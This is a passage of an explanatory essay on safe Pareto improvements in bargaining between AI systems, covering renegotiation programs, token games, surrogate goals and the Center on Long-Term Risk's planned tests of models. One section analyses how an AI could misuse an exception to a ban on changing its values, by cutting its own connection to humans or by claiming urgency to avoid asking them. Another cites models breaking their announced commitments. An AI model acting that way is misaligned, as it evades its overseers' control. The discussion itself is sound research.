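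The escape clause doesn't help much even if the rival can't see it in time and can't ask for more than 60%. The table gives A's payoffs, assuming that two AIs with escape clauses both withdraw and split the resource evenly.

| | B waits | B commits with the clause | B commits unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| **A commits with the clause** | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| **A commits unconditionally** | 60 | 60 | −50 |

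Committing with the clause is at least as good as waiting, whatever the other AI does, so neither AI has a reason to wait. But the four payoffs in the bottom right corner match those in the original game, with the clause in place of waiting. In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI therefore commits unconditionally 10% of the time, they still fight 1% of the time, and each still has an expected payoff of 49.

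*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* contains a similar case, in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The people meet only if both assistants choose the same time slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, both get 0.

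Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code before choosing. A stubborn program always picks its owner's favourite slot. An accommodating program does the same unless it finds that the other program is stubborn, in which case it picks the slot the other owner prefers. If these are the only two options, each person does better with a stubborn program if the chance that the other person's program is accommodating is more than one in four. If both people think the chance is higher than that, both submit stubborn programs and the two people don't meet. This can happen even though the programs can read each other, because each owner has to choose a program without seeing the other's choice.

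### Renegotiation programs

An agent with an escape clause is easy to exploit because it lowers its demand when challenged. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proposed that agents keep their demands and change only what happens if the demands clash. They call a commitment of this kind a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which bargains as the agent would have bargained anyway, and a rule for replacing wasteful outcomes with better ones. When it meets another program, it takes four steps:

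1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. It applies each side's replacement rule to that outcome. A rule may only choose something at least as good for both sides.
4. If both rules choose the same replacement, it plays its part in that. If not, it plays its part in the default outcome.

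In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor, and each will attempt a takeover if they can't agree. By default, A demands a 50% share and B demands 80%, and B will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same incompatible demands, but both then propose to attempt their takeovers without the device. This avoids the worst form of conflict, but they still haven't agreed on what would be fair, and one of them may still lose everything.

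The replacement can also be much milder, such as a simulated war whose result the agents honour. Either way, these programs satisfy participation independence, because A asks for 50% and B for 80% whether or not the other renegotiates.

The fourth step can fail. Suppose two countries would both rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it. One accepts only a lottery whose odds match its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only a coin toss. Their rules specify different replacements for war, so they go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. The parties have to agree on which improvement to make, which is another bargaining problem.

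A more elaborate renegotiation program therefore specifies a set of replacement outcomes that it would accept. If the two programs' sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Each set can also depend on the other program's set, so an agent can offer a modest fallback only to rivals with whom it would otherwise do worse. If its set were fixed, adding the fallback might leave the agent with that outcome when it could have had something better.

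### The floor under a costly war

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, explains for a wider audience how much the parties can guarantee themselves in this way. In its example, the Costly War game, Aliceland and Bobbesia contest a territory worth 100. They can divide it however they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. Each must commit to a bargaining strategy without knowing the other's.

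Aliceland may believe Bobbesia will probably give in to a demand for the whole territory but not to a smaller one. Aliceland then does best to demand everything. If Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland, they go to war and each gets −50.

Now suppose each country extends its set of acceptable replacements for war. Aliceland adds every outcome in which it gets at least 0 and Bobbesia gets exactly 0, and Bobbesia does the same with the roles swapped.

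| | Aliceland's payoff | Bobbesia's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | −50 | −50 |
| **Replacements that Aliceland adds** | 0 to 100 | 0 |
| **Replacements that Bobbesia adds** | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| **The only replacement that both add** | 0 | 0 |

The countries could reach the outcome in the last row by, for example, leaving the territory empty. This wastes all 100 units, but each country is 50 better off than after a war and no worse off than if it had conceded everything.

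In general, each party is guaranteed at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing. Macé and colleagues point out that two nuclear powers would avoid annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

An even split would be a much better fallback than an empty territory. But if Bobbesia demanded 60, leaving 40 for Aliceland, Aliceland could refuse and get 50 from the fallback.

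| What happens if the demands clash | Aliceland accepts 40 | Aliceland refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 40 | −50 |
| **The floor** | 40 | 0 |
| **An even split** | 40 | 50 |

If Bobbesia offered an even split as its fallback, Aliceland would do better to refuse Bobbesia's demand, so the offer would undermine the demand. With the floor as the fallback, Aliceland can never gain by refusing, however much Bobbesia demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that the parties can't always count on more than the floor, because under some beliefs that fit the paper's assumptions, a party has no incentive to offer anything better.

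The floor limits how bad a clash can be, but not how often the parties clash. It raises the value of a clash from −50 to 0, as making fights harmless did in the 60% game. In that game, AIs that took the change into account committed twice as often and ended up slightly worse off.

Yudkowsky's bargaining procedure, in which each side offers deals that are progressively worse for itself, gives the parties the same floor if they all use it. Macé and colleagues claim to add a reason for each party to opt in on its own, which is that it expects to do at least as well by adding the fallback to whatever program it was considering. If that is right, nobody has to organise an agreement to use such programs, but the claim depends on several assumptions.

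### Independence, readable code and a flaw

The parties must commit independently, meaning that each either believes its own choice is hardly any evidence about the others' choices or ignores such evidence when deciding. Two copies of the same AI system might well violate this assumption, since each could expect the other to make the same choice. The assumption suits a case like the 60% game, where both AIs commit before either can verify what the other has done, but not a race in which one party announces its commitment to influence the next.

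Unpublished work by the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the core argument holds without independence, but the center still wants to study what happens when one party moves first. Advanced AIs might respond to a commitment and also to the beliefs or decision theory behind it. The 2024 paper had already warned that a party that moves first might reveal private information by choosing to renegotiate. For example, if only those who fear a war offer a fallback, a rival could take the offer as a sign of weakness.

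The parties must also be able to read each other's programs and know each other's payoffs. Macé and colleagues think the result would extend fairly easily to private payoffs, since agents could commit to disclosing them on certain conditions. Perfectly readable commitments are a stronger requirement, because each side has to know what the other's program will do and what it would have done against a different program.

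Finally, each party must believe that the others won't bargain harder to punish it for offering the fallback. The original argument was that they would have no reason to, because Aliceland adds no outcome to its set that is both better for Bobbesia and worse for Aliceland than the one they would otherwise have reached. So Bobbesia can't gain by removing other outcomes from its own set to force Aliceland to accept one of the new ones.

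Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the work, found a flaw in this argument. In the published version, a party offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same general type of program, however aggressively they renegotiate, so a rival has less to lose by becoming more aggressive.

The Costly War payoffs can illustrate this. Suppose that Bobbesia could settle for an even split, worth 50, or hold out for 80, which Aliceland will accept with probability s. If Aliceland refuses and they go to war, holding out is worth

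80s − 50(1 − s)

This exceeds 50 only if s is above about 77%. If Aliceland has promised the fallback, Bobbesia gets 0 instead of −50 when Aliceland refuses. Holding out is then worth 80s, which exceeds 50 if s is above 62.5%. For any s between those figures, Aliceland's promise makes Bobbesia hold out when it would otherwise have settled, so Aliceland may regret the promise.

The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional as well, so that Aliceland extends the fallback only to a rival that doesn't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. Because Aliceland can read Bobbesia's program, it could work out which replacements Bobbesia would accept with and without the offer, and withdraw the offer if it made those replacements less favourable to Aliceland.

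DiGiovanni writes in the 2026 agenda that this seems straightforward but still needs a formal check. Macé and colleagues originally called their assumptions about beliefs mild, but changed this to "arguably strong" in the July 2026 revision of their post. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the no-punishment assumption is hard to believe for programs that offer the fallback unconditionally. The repair would also fail against a rival that bargains harder against every user of SPIs without looking at the terms of the offer.

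### Renegotiation compared with surrogate goals

Bob can adopt a surrogate goal without Alice changing anything, whereas a renegotiation program works only if the other side has one too. In the discussion of the post, one of its authors argued that this difference may matter less than it seems, because if each party prefers to use renegotiation whatever the others do, they can all adopt it separately. The same author pointed out that an agent can renegotiate without changing its goals in general, which might avoid unwanted side effects, such as Bob's agent campaigning against people who burn banknotes.

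Surrogate goals may be easier to verify, because Alice may need to know only that Bob's agent has the goal and will keep it, not how the agent would have bargained without it. This advantage is smaller if Alice also worries that the agent has become less willing to give in to threats in general, since she then needs to know how it would have behaved without the goal.

The two methods also differ in timing. A surrogate goal arguably has to be in place before the agent makes its bargaining commitments, so that the agent already minds surrogate threats when it commits. A renegotiation program and the demand inside it can take effect together, as they do in the formal model. The order therefore matters less, but only if the people who write the default demand don't raise it because they know about the fallback. This condition, foreknowledge independence, is as hard to guarantee here as with surrogate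 goals.

### Token games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that don't require anyone to read an agent's code or inspect its goals. They consider only commitments that an observer can check afterwards from the parties' actions. Courts or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce such commitments.

Their main example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. By default, each country claims the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. Instead of doing this straight away, they could play a token game. Each privately writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The words have no effect in themselves, but the countries have promised in advance to carry out a plan for each combination. In the table, the first number in each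 cell is the first country's payoff.

| | Default game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose announcement** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first chooses navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second chooses navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both choose navy** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff v in the default game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve by tossing a coin between a real war and joint control.)

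Every row can improve because the promises make new outcomes achievable. Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters. Neither would normally do so, because a country that claims everything provokes international outrage and loses badly to a rival that claims less. But if both claim everything and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, for a total of 7, which is higher than any total in the default game. If only the first country writes "navy", they hold a lottery that gives the 8 to the first country two times in three and to the second otherwise. On average, the first country gets 5 and the second gets 2.

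The token game has the same strategic structure as the original, so the countries should play it the same way. In the symmetric equilibrium, each chooses the navy 3 times in 13 in either game. The token game raises each country's expected payoff from about 1.5 to about 2.9 and halves the risk of war, from about 5% to under 3%.

The token game doesn't require anyone to believe in a surrogate goal, because the countries play for real stakes and may still have to fight. It also removes part of the moral hazard problem, because it changes every payoff by the same formula, whereas a surrogate goal improves only the outcome of a conflict. So a country has no reason to choose the navy more often in the token game. It might still start more disputes, since they now turn out better for it.

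The same paper considers parties that can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and make their actions depend on it, which is close to renegotiation. If all of them can do this, an SPI exists whenever the default game still contains a wasteful outcome after obviously bad options are dropped. The paper also covers simple promises never to take certain actions. These are easy to check afterwards, but finding out whether any combination of them would be an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Token games like the one above do have a fast method, which helps parties that have little time before somebody commits.

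### How often token games can help

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later paper (2026), the players can also promise to destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game.

Payments can help in the paper's first example, a version of Chicken. Driver 2 can also concede, an option the earlier table left out, which gives 8 to Driver 1 and 0 to Driver 2. Without a payment, Driver 2 would never do this, since swerving is always better. But the drivers can promise that if only Driver 1 plays the token for driving on, Driver 2 will concede and Driver 1 will hand over 3 of the 8. They then get 5 and 3 rather than 5 and 1. With similar promises for the other cases, each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the result of a clash rises from −9 to −2, although a clash still leads to a real crash 5 times in 12.

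Without the option to concede, payments between the drivers don't help. When one driver gets 5 and the other 1, their total is 6, the most they can have between them. Neither payoff can rise without the other falling, so a token game that harms nobody must leave both unchanged. The same is true with the roles reversed. Each driver's formula must therefore leave both 1 and 5 unchanged, and the only straight-line formula that does so leaves every payoff unchanged.

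An outsider can get around this. The drivers might agree that after a clash of tokens they will both swerve and owe the outsider money. The clash still hurts them, but they don't crash, and the outsider pays them in advance for the contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such SPIs exist in essentially every game in which the players' total payoff varies between outcomes. The contract requires a trustworthy outsider with enough money, which may be hard to find for a dispute between great powers.

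They also tested the methods on randomly generated games. With the new kinds of promise, especially payments, SPIs were available considerably more often and produced larger gains than with earlier methods. Random games may not resemble real disputes, so these results are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often any would work in practice.

Renegotiation can improve the outcome of Chicken without payments or outsiders, but it can leave drivers worse off if they change their plans because of it. The floor in that game is 1, so renegotiation would raise the payoff from a clash from −9 to 1, which helps drivers who were going to crash anyway. But a driver who swerves while the other drives on also gets 1, so driving on would never be worse than swerving. If both drivers foresee this, both drive on and each gets 1, compared with an expected payoff of about 2.7 in the symmetric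 equilibrium of the original game.

The countries and drivers have to agree on a token game before they play. If one driver has already thrown out the steering wheel, it is too late to write choices on pieces of paper.

### Commitments that allow for new ideas

All these rules specify in advance how to respond to what the other side might do. An agent that commits in a hurry may not have thought of an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin worried that commitment races might push early AI systems into updateless policies while the systems are still unaware of much that matters. They proposed a way for such an agent to revise its policy without giving up updatelessness.

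The proposal distinguishes learning a fact from conceiving of a new possibility. In the earlier example of the predictor and the coin, an updateless agent that sees heads still pays the 100 dollars, because it had already considered the possibility of heads when it chose its policy.

But suppose it now occurs to the agent for the first time that the predictor may be crazy. The post includes a possibility of this kind. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a crazy predictor gives the 1,000 dollars on tails only to those who would refuse to pay on heads. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of this at the outset. If that prior gives a crazy predictor probability x, a policy of paying is worth 450 − 500x dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 500x, so the agent should pay if x is below 0.45 and refuse if x is above it. A less open-minded agent would go on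 judging its policy by the old prior, which left out crazy predictors. The discussion of *open minded updatelessness* defends the revised prior as the better guide when the two disagree.

The same approach could apply to a surrogate goal. Bob might install one and later realise that threats can come from a coalition of rivals, each of whom would lose something different by burning money. If his commitment is open-minded, he can replace the goal with one he would have chosen had he thought of coalitions. But he can't replace it merely because he learns that Alice is about to threaten him, since he knew from the start that somebody might.

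Alice may find it hard to tell the difference. Once she has threatened to burn her money, Bob has a strong incentive to come up with a new idea. She would need to see how his agent decides whether something counts as a new possibility, and that may be harder than checking that the agent has a given goal. She could also exploit the rule by drawing the agent's attention to possibilities that would lead it to revise its policy in her favour.

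So open-mindedness makes it less costly to commit early in ignorance, but also makes early commitments less credible.

### Deals that need uncertainty

Although it usually seems prudent to wait and think before making a lasting commitment, some agreements are attractive only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner can't buy insurance against a lightning strike that has already happened. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this point to agreements made before AI transforms the world. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources.

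Suppose each side has a 50% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. If each side values resources by their order of magnitude (so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000), the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side about 5,000 units, so both should prefer that. The table shows how the value of the gamble changes as one side pulls ahead, under the same assumptions.

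| Chance that the US wins | Guaranteed amount worth as much to the US as the gamble | Guaranteed amount worth as much to China as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 2.5 |
| 95% | about 6,300 | about 1.6 |

By the last row, the United States would reject an even split. Forethought calculates that both sides would accept an even split only if the chance of an American victory is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, they could still agree on an unequal division, but the gain from any deal shrinks towards zero as the result becomes certain. Waiting to learn more therefore leaves both sides worse off on average.

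Such a deal is worth little unless the eventual winner honours it. A bad reputation or sanctions won't deter a country that can take nearly everything by breaking its word, so promises that others can check only afterwards aren't enough. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither can ever win outright, or could use AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their makers. It also accepts that rash agreements could do great harm, and considers expiry dates and narrower deals. It tentatively concludes that early deals between major powers are the most promising kind but also the hardest to bring about.

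An SPI depends on uncertainty in a different way. Even if everyone knows that Aliceland would win a war, both countries can gain by giving Aliceland the territory without fighting, because they avoid the damage of war. That gain can disappear if a country learns that there will be no fight. If Aliceland becomes certain that Bobbesia will surrender, Aliceland gains nothing from a less harmful substitute for war, although Bobbesia may still want one in case Aliceland is wrong.

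## How the option to adopt later can be lost

Bob can safely delay giving his agent a surrogate goal only if he will still be able to do it later and Alice will still have a reason to go along with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats these as separate problems. An early decision can remove the means of carrying out an SPI, which DiGiovanni calls implementation lock-out, or the other parties' reason to agree to one, which he calls incentive lock-out.

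### Losing the means or the other side's cooperation

Suppose Bob plans to add the surrogate goal next year. In the meantime, he deploys an agent whose instructions nobody can alter, so that rivals will take its demands seriously. The instructions don't cover surrogate threats, and Bob can no longer add anything about them, a problem called implementation lock-out.

Now suppose Bob keeps full control of the agent but spends the year training it to demand more, because he expects the surrogate goal to make conflict harmless. He can still install the goal, but he may face incentive lock-out: if Alice sees that the prospect of a surrogate goal has made his agent greedier, she may refuse to respond to the goal to avoid rewarding him. Bob could also cause incentive lock-out just by moving second, because a threat that is easier to carry out has no extra value to Alice once she is certain that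 he will give in.

Implementation lock-out is easier to notice than incentive lock-out, because Bob can check what his own agent is able to do, while incentive lock-out depends on what Alice believes about him. Guarding against one can even cause the other. For example, if Bob assures his staff that they will always be able to add a surrogate goal, the people who set the agent's demands have less reason to fear a conflict.

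Bob can make some commitments and still keep the option open. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two AIs that can prepare before they bargain. Each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, seek or avoid information about the other's commitments, and spend time thinking or developing new abilities. Bargaining starts once each knows the complete procedure the other has committed to. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might make some partial commitments early but wait to choose a complete procedure until it has learned more.

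One of his examples of a partial commitment is handing later decisions to a successor that has a surrogate goal. In this model, Bob could install the goal now and leave open what his agent will demand. But some partial commitments are dangerous. A vow never to accept less than 60% of a resource is also partial, and two AIs that both make it about the same resource are bound to clash.

An AI might also refuse to receive news of its rival's commitments so that the rival can't influence it by committing first. DiGiovanni calls this risky, because the rival might do the same. It could also defeat a surrogate goal. If Alice is already refusing such news when Bob installs his surrogate goal, she won't learn about it and will go on threatening to run the advertisements.

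### A ban on changing values

The agenda's main example of implementation lock-out is a sensible-looking safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. Some developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals adopt the rule because they worry that their AI might drift away from the values they intended. The AI can then adopt a surrogate goal only while there are humans alive to approve it. If a war between AIs wipes out humanity and the developers' AI survives, it still obeys the rule, so it has to face its remaining rivals without a surrogate goal.

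DiGiovanni proposes an exception that would let the AI change its values to adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot possibly check with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk that the AI ends up with values its makers didn't want.

The exception wouldn't have prevented the war in the example, and would help only in later conflicts. It also doesn't cover humans who are reachable but slow. If Alice's AI will bind itself in ten seconds and Bob takes an hour to answer messages, his agent can check with him, but his answer will come too late. Developers could extend the exception to urgent cases, but an AI could then avoid asking at any time by claiming urgency.

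An AI might misjudge even the narrow exception, for instance by mistaking a broken network connection for the loss of everyone it could ask. It might also misuse the exception by cutting the connection itself and then calling the values it wants a surrogate goal. In its research on misbehaviour, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly distinguishes models that make an ordinary mistake from models that understand they are in conflict with their operator and act anyway. Better instructions might prevent the mistake but wouldn't stop an AI that is looking for a loophole.

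Ordinary outages will be far more common than the end of humanity, and the AI has to decide in each one whether the exception applies. Suppose there are 100 outages for every case of real isolation, and a wrong change of values does as much harm as a surrogate goal would prevent in real isolation. The exception then does more good than harm only if the AI wrongly uses it in fewer than one outage in 100. However, an AI that is determined to change its values and is beyond its makers' reach could break the original rule anyway, so the exception adds risk mainly with AIs that respect the wording of their rules but not the purpose.

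Developers could reduce this risk by choosing the surrogate goal themselves and letting the AI activate it only after, say, 30 days without human contact. The AI would then have much less to judge. But it would have no protection during those 30 days, and the goal might not suit the rivals it meets. Developers who know enough about surrogate goals to write such a clause could also approve a goal before they deploy the AI, and then the AI would never need the exception. The advantage of an exception is that it takes almost no effort and lets developers put off choosing a goal.

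A less drastic permission might be enough. A concession-equivalent policy can deflect threats without a new goal, so developers could state that their ban on changing values doesn't cover such policies. The drawback, as with the three-step procedure, is that the agent would have no stake in the threats it provokes.

### Tests of current models

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make mistakes that could lead to lock-out. The table lists the six kinds of failure in its agenda, with invented examples.

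| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| **Endorsing a commitment that may rule out SPIs** | Bob asks for instructions that his agent can never change, and the model writes them without mentioning the drawback |
| **Failing to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable** | Bob and Alice ask how to limit the damage if their talks fail, and the model discusses only who should give way |
| **Misunderstanding the concept** | The model says that paying Alice to go away is an SPI |
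| **Reasoning badly about SPIs** | The model rejects a surrogate goal because it assumes that Alice must lose whatever Bob gains |
| **Overconfidence** | The model says that everyone accepts foreknowledge independence as a requirement |
| **Failing to deliberate** | The model has a week to decide and plenty of relevant papers, but commits at once |

The center intends to start with conversations and then move on to AI agents that negotiate through subagents. Later tests would use existing simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The center also wants to find out whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improve its behaviour.

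The center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, which would make progress hard to measure. If models failed on 1% of prompts, for example, testers would need roughly 4,700 prompts with reading material and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the material halved the failure rate. The center is also unsure how much it can learn about future models from the behaviour of current ones.

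Since publishing the agenda in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. It is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. The center says its "very limited capacity" has held the work back. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes the workflow, the next steps and what should count as a clear failure, and invites collaborators to a private code repository. Neither the update nor the guide's abstract gives a failure rate, and no public figures seem to exist as of October 2026.

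Other studies of bargaining offer indirect evidence. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each trying to do well for its own group. One representative proposed a plan, and if anyone voted no, every group got a fallback payoff. The proposer knew all the payoffs and that it needed three yes votes. Even so, it chose a plan that benefited every group in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

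Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have chosen one of them about 30 times. The hint therefore raised the model to roughly chance. The game had no irreversible commitments or SPIs, but the result suggests that a model can overlook a deal that is good for everyone even when it has all the information it needs, and that a small addition to the prompt can make a large difference.

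Models can also disagree about what a commitment is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three advanced models play six repeated games in which each model made a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. So what a model says about irreversible commitments in conversation may not predict whether it would make one or mean to keep it. Testers would learn more by giving models a way to make binding commitments and watching whether they use it than by asking for their views.

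The surrogate-goal experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a surrogate goal, not whether they would preserve the chance to adopt one.

### How much to leave to later systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It mainly asks AI companies to keep the option open where this is cheap, and isn't yet pushing for expensive or far-reaching changes to training. It hopes to produce a checklist of warning signs that AIs and their human overseers could consult before making commitments. Companies could also include good explanations of SPIs in their training data. The center might drop the checklist if most of the risk turns out to come from commitment races, which a checklist would do little to stop, or from ignorance, which the explanations alone might fix.

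One could argue that even this is premature. If future systems will understand bargaining far better than people do, people could focus on making those systems trustworthy and leave surrogate goals to them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* encourages this view, since it treats commitment races as easy for a superintelligence to solve.

DiGiovanni agrees that some of the work can wait, but thinks that early AI systems or their makers may make bad decisions first. Commitment races are subtle, and a system that has never reflected on them may handle them badly even if it is excellent at science or teamwork. Its makers could also limit its options, for instance by training it to follow a fair bargaining policy and taking no other precautions. Such an AI will sometimes fight a rival that has already committed, and without an SPI those fights will do real harm.

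He also argues that people may need to start early on making cooperative commitments credible. Even an AI that understands surrogate goals perfectly can't use one if its rivals can't verify that it has adopted it. Developers who plan to leave the decision to a later system still need some idea of which present choices would remove the option.

Greater intelligence may not settle every question the decision depends on. Before doing something irreversible, an AI would ideally work out what would count as a catastrophic mistake. That depends on how it should form beliefs, which decision theory it should follow and even how it should approach philosophical questions. Nobody can check the answers the way they could check a calculation. Telling the AI to do what its makers would want after ideal reflection doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to decide what counts as ideal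 reflection.

In the 60% game, the answer to such a question can determine whether an AI commits. Suppose that two AIs are near-copies of each other, and that each thinks the other is only 5% likely to commit. An AI that treats the other's choice as fixed commits, as before. An AI that treats its own choice as strong evidence of its copy's choice compares both waiting (50) with both committing (−50), so it waits. If both commit and fight, an AI that uses the first method can regard the result as bad luck, while one that uses the second would call it an obvious blunder. The first AI therefore won't necessarily learn from experience to change its method, and its successors may inherit that method.

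DiGiovanni suggests that developers could at least tell AIs to be cautious about difficult questions of decision theory when the AIs think they must act without consulting humans. But too much caution can also cause lock-out. The center's worry about delaying useful commitments is one reason it focuses on clear mistakes about SPIs rather than trying to change how models bargain in general.
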